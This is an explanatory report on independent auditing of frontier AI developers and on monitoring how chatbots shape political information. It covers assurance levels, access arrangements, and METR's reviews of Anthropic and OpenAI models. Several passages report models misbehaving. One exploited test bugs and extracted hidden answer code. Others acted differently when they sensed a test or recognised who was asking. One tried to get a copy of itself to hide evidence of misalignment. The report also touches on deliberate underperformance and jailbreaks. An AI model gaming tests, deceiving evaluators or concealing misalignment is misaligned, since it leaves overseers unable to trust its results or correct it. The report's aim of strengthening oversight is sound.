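# Independent bodies that audit frontier AI developers and measure how language models affect information and power

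## What these organisations are for and why they have been proposed

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from the companies that sell them. Researchers have therefore proposed permanent organisations, independent of the companies, that would check the companies' claims and measure how the models affect public life. The proposals concern frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are at or within about a year of the state of the art.

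Auditors check the claims that developers make about their models. Suppose a developer announces that its new model rarely gives false medical information, and a hospital is considering offering the model to patients. The hospital can read the announcement and try the model, but it cannot see how the developer chose the test questions or whether the developer left an earlier, worse result unreported. An auditor would examine the company's internal test records and publish a verdict on the claim.

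The other job is to measure how language models change what people are told. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes his research group's study of how models make voting recommendations in Japan. Every model told users with left-of-centre views to vote for the Japanese Communist Party. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their articles, while the party kept its newspaper's full archive open to them. This could have happened without anyone at an AI company planning it, and a voter who asked one chatbot one question could not have noticed the pattern.

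### Definitions

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of chemistry questions or a staged situation that gives the model a chance to deceive. *Verification* means checking whether a specific claim by a developer is true, such as the amount of computing power it reports using in training. An *audit* verifies a developer's claims and assesses its practice against a standard, using non-public information for both. These definitions largely follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long paper by 48 authors that argues for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

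Many computer scientists use "audit" in another sense, to mean querying a system from outside with controlled inputs. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) uses the word this way and contrasts such one-off studies with *longitudinal monitoring*, which means asking models the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers. Monitoring records only the answers, so measuring their effect on people requires an *experiment*, in which researchers randomly assign participants to use a chatbot or not, then compare what the two groups know, believe or do.

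The *informational effects* of language models are their effects on the quality of the information people receive and on who has power over it. Quality can suffer when an answer is false, when it is accurate but leans to one side because it relies on a single partisan source, or when the model declines to answer. Power here means control over what other people are told and over the decisions that follow. A developer has this power when changing a model's default instructions alters the answers that millions of people get, and a government has it if it can press the developer to make that change. Ordinary users can also gain power, for example when a chatbot helps them understand a ballot measure that they would otherwise have needed an expert to explain.

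### The case for outside scrutiny

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They know how they trained each model, under what conditions they ran each test and which results they left out, and they use some models only inside the company. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may fail to anticipate how a product will cause harm outside the company, and that close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts. Safety staff can also face pressure to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

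Developers also choose what to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how they make that choice. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely the work of outsiders. The reporting was scored on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant that the report did not mention the subject, 1 that it mentioned it vaguely, 2 that it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 that it gave enough detail to understand the result. The developers' reports averaged 0.72 and the outside evaluations 2.62.

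Part of that gap probably comes from the study's design. Each subject that a developer skipped lowered its average, whereas the outside studies each focused on one of the seven subjects and were mainly peer-reviewed. The trend over time is harder to explain this way. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias scores fell less steadily, from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who work for developers, one called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad.

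Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a model for bias by putting questions to it, but they cannot learn this way how many people labelled the training data, or in which countries. Only 12% of the developers' reports covered this labour, and almost no outside work did. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on public trust and on the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people deploy a model. Their count therefore omits much of what the term "informational effects" covers.

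More disclosure would help with labour or energy use, but it works less well for safety and security, where some of the relevant evidence is confidential for good reason. A developer that published exactly how its filters catch requests for help with a weapon would teach people how to get past them. Even when a developer publishes a test result, readers have to trust that it ran the test as described, and they often lack the expertise to judge whether the test was a good one. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. They propose an approach borrowed from accounting, in which an outside expert examines the sensitive records and publishes a conclusion without making the records public.

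There is some evidence that this sort of scrutiny finds problems. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and the developers then fixed them. Those developers had agreed to take part, so we can learn little from these cases about how an audit would go at a company with something to hide.

The argument for measuring informational effects depends more on timing than on secrecy. A chatbot's answers differ between users and change without notice, and Metaxa and Engler stress that researchers cannot go back and ask last month's model whether someone was eligible to vote in a primary. Researchers therefore have to record the answers as they appear. The audits Brundage and colleagues describe would not do this. Their list of risks includes large-scale disinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots, but they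 did not design their framework to cover the slower ways AI changes society.

### How many people ask chatbots about news and politics

How urgent this second job is depends on how many people rely on chatbots for news and political information. American polls from 2026 seem inconsistent at first. In August, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). An earlier survey put the share who use chatbots for news at 13% in February (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup found in May that only 7% relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). But Metaxa and Engler cite a March poll in which 46% had used AI to get news at least occasionally.

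Most of the disagreement comes from how the surveys word their questions. Pew's 15% leaves out a further 20% who get news from chatbots "rarely", while 57% of Gallup's respondents did not use AI for news at all. Counting everyone who ever does, the figures are roughly 35% in the August Pew survey, 43% in the Gallup poll and 46% in the March poll. Regular users are a much smaller group, and only 1% of Americans in Haner's figures prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news.

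The pattern is similar across the dozens of countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year and reached 17% in the youngest age group, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable another source is, so a chatbot's slant could also affect how these people read other sources.

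Political use is rarer. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information on the midterms in October. According to a local news site's report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. This group had only 427 respondents, so the margin of error is almost six points. Still, 40% of 8% is about 3% of adults, or several million people. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of Americans surveyed said they would not be comfortable letting a chatbot help them pick a candidate.

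Just before the vote, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The numbers are a reason to start measuring early, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline once chatbot use has become general. None of this means that chatbots have replaced the news.

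### Objections

Companies that sell to banks and hospitals have reputations to lose, which may deter them from making false claims even without a new institution. The evidence suggests that this works only for matters buyers examine. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report most fully on sensitive content, which interviewees attributed partly to corporate customers' fear of embarrassment. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only when these support product adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Brundage and colleagues add that if buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost. Audits would help buyers tell them apart. It is unclear whether companies will pay for rigorous audits voluntarily, and at the end of 2025 only a few developers were taking part in outside assessments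 at all.

Some would rather leave the work to governments, which have legal powers and answer to voters. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists they need or to match the industry's pace, and that no single institution should have all the power over AI oversight. They want private auditors to work under public rules, with the state accrediting auditors and punishing negligent ones. Some of the cases they draw on are failures. Private auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and regulators deferred to Boeing's self-certification before the 737 MAX crashes. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on the quality of public supervision. The case against a government monopoly is stronger for informational effects, because a government that grades what chatbots say about politics has an obvious interest in the result.

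A third complaint is that nobody can audit against standards that do not exist. This applies to judging whether a developer's practices are adequate, but not to verifying its claims, which takes only the claims and the evidence for them. If a developer reports that outside experts tested a model for two weeks, an auditor can find out whether they did without a standard, but needs one to judge whether two weeks was enough. Brundage and colleagues accept that standards are immature, but they point to companies' own safety policies, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and recent state laws in California and New York as places to start. In their comparison, standards are thinnest for harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. The state laws do not cover these harms, and company policies cover them only in part.

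Audits could also entrench the largest firms. An audit takes money and staff time, which a company with thousands of employees can spare more easily than a newcomer can. The proposal limits the burden by applying only to companies near the frontier and by offering lighter and heavier levels of scrutiny. But a small firm that caught up would come into scope just as it began to threaten the leaders. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation because they worry that responsible developers will pay for audits while their rivals skip them. Universal audits would solve that problem, but the burden would still be heavier for newcomers unless audits became cheaper or someone else paid for them.

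### Who does the work now

Brundage and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that full frontier auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Several organisations do parts of it, and some of them employ people who co-wrote the paper. Those people bring practical knowledge to it, but they also have an interest in seeing demand for audits grow.

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is an American non-profit that studies what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 METR also came close to auditing in the strict sense when it published a review of one section of Anthropic's own risk report.

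Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in tests for deception, including whether a model will hide its aims from the people overseeing it. It has worked with developers to evaluate their models before release.

Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. It builds tools that help people examine how AI systems behave and what goes on inside them, so its work is closer to supplying methods than to inspecting companies.

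AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on how audits should be done. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the institute is not "trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans some pilot projects. AVERI staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside assessors. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

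The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release, by agreement with the developers. They have had some of the deepest access of any outsiders, which in some trials included models' written reasoning and internal documents. They are independent of the companies but not of the governments that fund them.

University groups do most of the work on models and politics. At the University of Pennsylvania, Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks models the same questions about hundreds of social topics every week. Hall's group at Stanford, Free Systems, releases new research every week because it considers ordinary academic publishing too slow for a product that changes this fast.

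Few of these bodies both audit developers and measure how models affect information and power. The British institute comes closest, because its researchers have also run experiments on political persuasion. The split is partly practical, since an auditor needs a developer's trust and access to its records, while someone who monitors models' answers mainly needs money to query the models and somewhere to store the replies.

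Calls for independent monitoring have come from both sides of American politics. Rozado (2025), writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argued that most chatbots leaned left and asked for "independent platforms that monitor and document political bias". Metaxa and Engler, who call a Trump administration order on AI procurement "misguided and harmful", want a similar record. Rozado wants models to stay neutral on lawful differences of value, but Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality serves the public when, as they see it, misinformation is more common on the right. They also cite research in which training models for truthfulness moved them to the left. A monitoring body could publish the models' answers without settling whether models should be neutral, but scoring those answers for bias would require it to take a position.

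## How a developer's claim is audited

The hospital in the earlier example has only the developer's word that a new model rarely gives false medical information. An auditor could check that claim using the process that Brundage and colleagues propose. The figures in this example are illustrative.

### From a claim to a verdict

Nobody could prove the claim wrong as worded, because "rarely" has no number attached and "false" could cover anything from a fatal dose to an outdated drug name. The auditor therefore rewrites it as a claim that a test could disprove: when the released model, in its standard settings, answers the kinds of questions patients ask, fewer than one answer in a hundred contains an error that a doctor would call dangerous. The company may object that it never promised this much, in which case the hospital learns before any testing that the original claim promised less.

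Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what evidence would settle the claim and how much of it is needed. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, as scientists do with experiments, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. In this case the auditor would want the company's complete test records, including unpublished runs, and proof that the model the company tested is the one it sells. The auditor also needs new test questions, since the company may have trained the model on the old ones. By planting a few distinctive phrases among the new questions, the auditor can later check whether the company trained on those too.

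Suppose doctors grade the answers to 300 fresh questions and find no dangerous error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Fifty clean answers would be much weaker evidence, because a model with a 1% error rate would produce them about 60% of the time. The calculation is valid only if the questions resemble what patients ask, and the auditor may need the company's own records to check this. If the company withholds them without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

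The company then reads a draft. It is allowed to show that the auditor tested an outdated version or misread a log, and to supply further evidence, but not to negotiate the verdict. Because this limit is hard to enforce, Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's objections, including them in the final record where appropriate, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The auditor's final report sets out what the audit covered, how much assurance it offers, the conclusion and the reasoning. It should also state when the conclusion expires. For the medical claim, the auditor might conclude that the March version met the standard for questions in English with web search turned off. That conclusion would lapse once the company changed the model, its instructions or its filters, and the company would have to warn the auditor of such changes. There is still no agreement on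 how large a change should trigger a new audit.

### Judging a whole company from one part

The hospital would learn little about the developer's other activities even from a sound verdict on the medical claim. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot has solid safeguards, while the company's engineers use a more capable model without those safeguards for their own work. A reader who took the finding about the chatbot as a verdict on the whole company would be making an abstraction error.

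The same mistake can arise with a single model. A developer can change how a model behaves without changing the model itself, by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may also help someone who splits the request into harmless-looking parts across several. And a company can guard its public service well but protect the files that contain the model poorly. Anyone who steals those files gets the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

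In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers, the company then raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Because the gap was outside the model, testing the model alone would probably not have exposed it.

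### The four AI Assurance Levels

How many such errors an auditor can rule out depends mostly on time and access. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe confidence in both favorable and unfavorable findings, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

The table summarises what Brundage and colleagues would require at each level. An auditor with *black-box* access sees only a model's outputs, one with *grey-box* access also sees some of its internals, and one with *white-box* access sees all of them.

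| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the organisation | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, their written reasoning, and a switch for the filters | Written statements, an organisation chart, some key staff | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
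| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Full access for several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

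At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interview a few people. This is enough to find abilities that show up under standard tests, or a glaring mismatch between a company's policy and its paperwork. The auditors will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, models the company has not mentioned, and differences between what staff write down and what they do. For example, they might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the tests used.

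Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and compare release checklists with what staff tell them. They also use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. For the medical claim, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the company's word that it had no unpublished bad results, while an AAL-2 auditor would search the logs for them. The AAL-2 auditor could then report that it had reproduced the company's results and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors.

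An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and they track its computing power so that a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. They could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company might still succeed by corrupting the monitoring software or colluding with others, or if someone had tampered with the chips before they arrived.

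AAL-4 is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would assume that the other side is trying to cheat. They would have chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they ran, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs and confirm, for example, that a company had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning a model for dangerous purposes. They could still miss cheating that used a technique nobody had thought of.

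Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Each level costs more than the one below. The levels also combine conditions that do not always occur together. In its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, for example, METR received extensive records, as at AAL-2, but lacked the means to check that they were genuine.

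### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports in which it makes its case for how much danger its own models pose. One section covers automated R&D, which is research done by AI, including research to improve AI. The worry is that models could speed up a developer's progress so much that new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can test or contain them.

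METR had already examined this section in the February edition. There, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also considered only full automation and overlooked that models could greatly speed up research well before then.

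METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers would not learn this from an audit that reported only "true" or "false", and they need to know it because a company that argues badly for a correct conclusion may be wrong next time.

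The claim in the August report was easier to test because it contained a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

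The public wording accurately described the central estimate, so an auditor who checked only that would have passed it. But 1.97 is too close to the threshold to show which side the company was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) therefore found it plausible that the models that existed on 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. These findings are consistent because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. A company that waits for its best estimate to pass the threshold before reporting a crossing gives up part of the warning.

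A companion study of the company's position in October supports this reading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official verdict and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

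The October work also avoided the error of judging progress from Anthropic's public models alone. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at those models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included, which no amount of testing the public models could have shown.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and in much of its access. The work took several months, and Anthropic provided internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. But this was largely the company's own data, and AAL-2 auditors are also supposed to repeat some of the company's tests and confirm which model they are examining. The assessment covered one kind of risk,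 whereas the proposed audits would cover the company's practices more broadly. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

METR's October review of a different section of the August report was much lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, which puts their review at or below the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count an earlier document review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic shared other material besides drafts of its report.

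### METR's pre-release evaluations of September 2026

METR also tests models shortly before they go on sale, and two of these evaluations appeared in September 2026. For each, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model. That was fairly generous by industry standards, since most of the earlier tests listed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* took one or two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before its launch in 2025.

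METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mostly on evidence from Anthropic: the company's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

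Three weeks later METR reported on Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tested on five tasks. It wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said in its evaluation of Opus 5.5 (2026) that it was not trying to verify that Anthropic had stayed within the thresholds in its own policies.

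Both evaluations roughly match AAL-1 in duration, access and reliance on the company's statements. At least the Opus 5.5 evaluation falls short of AAL-1 as an audit, because METR did not check whether the company complied with its policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version, which gives a company more influence than the right to correct factual errors. The texts appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

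Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows how external testing can seem to prove more than it does. It reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. A reader could easily conclude that outsiders had verified Anthropic's position on its threshold. Six weeks later, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration, which was about 2×. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but METR had also seen far more of the company by then. In a later summary of tests on another model, METR referred readers to the deeper study for its broader view.

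### Where audits break down

An auditor cannot test a developer's claim that it takes safety seriously. Even a claim with a number in it can be hard to test. To show that Anthropic's statement about "sustained" and "AI-attributable" acceleration was false, an auditor would need to know how long the acceleration must last, how fast the company would have moved without AI, and which measure of progress counts. Unless the company settles these questions beforehand, it can use any of them to justify saying "not yet" for some time after the threshold has been crossed. It could, for example, agree to treat the threshold as crossed as soon as its own estimate makes a factor of two plausible. Under that rule, and on the private figures, Anthropic would already have had to report a crossing in August.

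Auditors also struggle to show what a model cannot do if it passes every task they give it, though a single success may be enough to show what it can do. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions, and the results fitted the long-term trend, which a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic also supported.

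Cheating makes the problem worse. METR usually expresses software ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. During tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it relied on scores that OpenAI had shared and, again, on the trend.

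By November, METR staff were describing the difficulty as general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Auditors can write harder tasks, but models may soon become too capable for those as well. They can also study how much a company's research has actually sped up, as METR did at Anthropic, but this requires the company's cooperation.

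Even when the tests are good, audits are published too late to show whether today's models are safe. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 (2026) appeared on 9 November, but METR had recorded its observations on 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model. By the time the evaluation appeared, METR had already published the more thorough study of Anthropic. The verdict on the August risk report also came out in November and concerned models from mid-July. Brundage and colleagues propose combining automated monitoring with findings that expire, which would at least make clear when a finding is out of date.

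The hardest problem may be that a model can act differently when an auditor is watching. In August 2026 Transluce tested whether models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. It gave them details that a coding assistant normally has about its user, such as an email address and a note of the person's name and profession. The experiment covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models. The newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026) describes the effects of using well-known AI figures' identities as small but significant. These effects often persisted when the model did not mention recognising anyone.

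Small shifts of this kind would rarely overturn an audit, but they could matter when a result is close to a threshold or when auditors who are well known in the field work under their own names. Auditors can check for these shifts by repeating part of the audit under several real people's identities, with their consent, and comparing the results. Using invented users is a weaker check, because a model that reacts to a famous name has no such reason to react to a made-up one. An auditor who only reads the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition would miss many of the cases that Transluce found.

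Models that recognise the test may pose a bigger problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

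Anthropic's own data suggest that evaluation awareness is common. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, signs inside the model indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, an auditor knows that the test results are distorted but cannot correct for it.

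METR found some reassurance in how GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model had cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents inside the company, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. A later model with a cleaner record might behave better, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that distinguishing these cases requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

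## Access to models, records and staff, and the right to publish

An auditor can check only what the developer shares, and may not be allowed to publish all of it. A company can give broad access and still restrict publication, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, when it gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data but redacted much of the key evidence.

### What a developer can hand over

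The easiest arrangement for a developer is to let outsiders test the product that customers already use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the product's filters can hide how capable the model is. Limits on the number of questions can also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Because this testing happens after release, customers already have access to any dangerous ability the model has.

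A developer can instead supply a version without safeguards before release. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the finished model. The unprotected version shows what someone could do after getting past the filters, but an auditor needs the finished one to test whether the filters work. OpenAI reported that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked every serious cyber jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) that its testers had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. A dishonest evaluator could also use an unprotected model to help carry out a cyberattack.

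Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI let METR read the raw text. This reasoning can show whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability, refused or underperformed on purpose. A rival that obtained the text could train its own model to imitate the reasoning.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors should look inside a model as well as read its output, because the output is less useful if the model has detected that it is being tested. An auditor who can read the activations, the numbers a model computes while it works, can search them for signs that it has recognised a test. Access to internals also helps auditors find weaknesses they would miss from outside. But it can expose the model's design. According to Charnock and colleagues, even log-probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigns to each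 possible next word, can reveal details of its size and architecture. With full access, someone could try to steal the model itself.

Auditors need a developer's records to judge the company as well as the model. Incident records show what went wrong in practice and whether anyone noticed. The incident records that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A short test might never have produced this behavior. Logs of decisions can show whether managers knew of a bad result when they approved a launch. Sharing incident records may expose customers' data or unfixed security holes, while sharing decision logs reveals business plans.

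Interviews help auditors understand what they find in the records. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues once skipped some ideas because each would have taken a day or two to test, but tried far more of them with AI's help, a change no benchmark score would have shown. Staff can also tell auditors what they have failed to ask about. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). What auditors learn in interviews is hard to contain, because someone who assesses several companies may carry know-how between them without copying any files.

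### Access levels for the European code of practice

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not explain what any of these means in practice. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each phrase.

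AL1, their reading of "best practice", gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information about the model. They think it could suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, for "the state of the art", gives evaluators grey-box access and substantial information, and could suit a release significantly more capable than the last. AL3, the "more innovative" level, gives them white-box access and comprehensive information, including details of training data, internal test results and safeguards. It might be appropriate when a model is a step change in capability or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. These levels describe what an evaluator receives and are separate from the similarly abbreviated AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

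The time evaluators get to test a model varies as much as their access to it. Some have had no access before release and some less than a week, while others have had more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and repeat their tests. More time can also help the developer, because a rushed evaluator may overestimate a danger as well as miss one.

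The levels would give regulators and companies a common vocabulary, which they now lack. But the levels are one group's interpretation of the Code, and the group expects the standards to change. The scale also treats access to the model and information about it as increasing together, though an auditor can have much of one and little of the other. In its autumn study at Anthropic, METR received internal training metrics and spoke to the researchers behind them but, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. For those models, METR had less than AL1 access and far more than AL1 information. Charnock and colleagues designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, where an evaluator can do little without the model. A regulator using it to audit whole companies would need to grade access and information separately.

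### Protecting the company and the auditor

Banks and drug makers already let inspectors read confidential information, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using the same methods to audit AI developers. Inspectors might have to read sensitive documents in a room on the company's premises, with an escort. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which files each person opened. Each inspector sees only the records their task requires.

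A developer can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few named members of the auditor's team, who report their conclusions to the others. Fewer people can then leak it, but the rest of the team cannot check the reasoning, so a mistake by the small group may go unnoticed.

When an auditor needs only totals, a program can read the records instead. It could search a million log entries for filter failures and return a count and a short summary, without showing anyone the entries. The auditor would then have to check the program, perhaps by planting known failures among the entries and seeing whether it found them.

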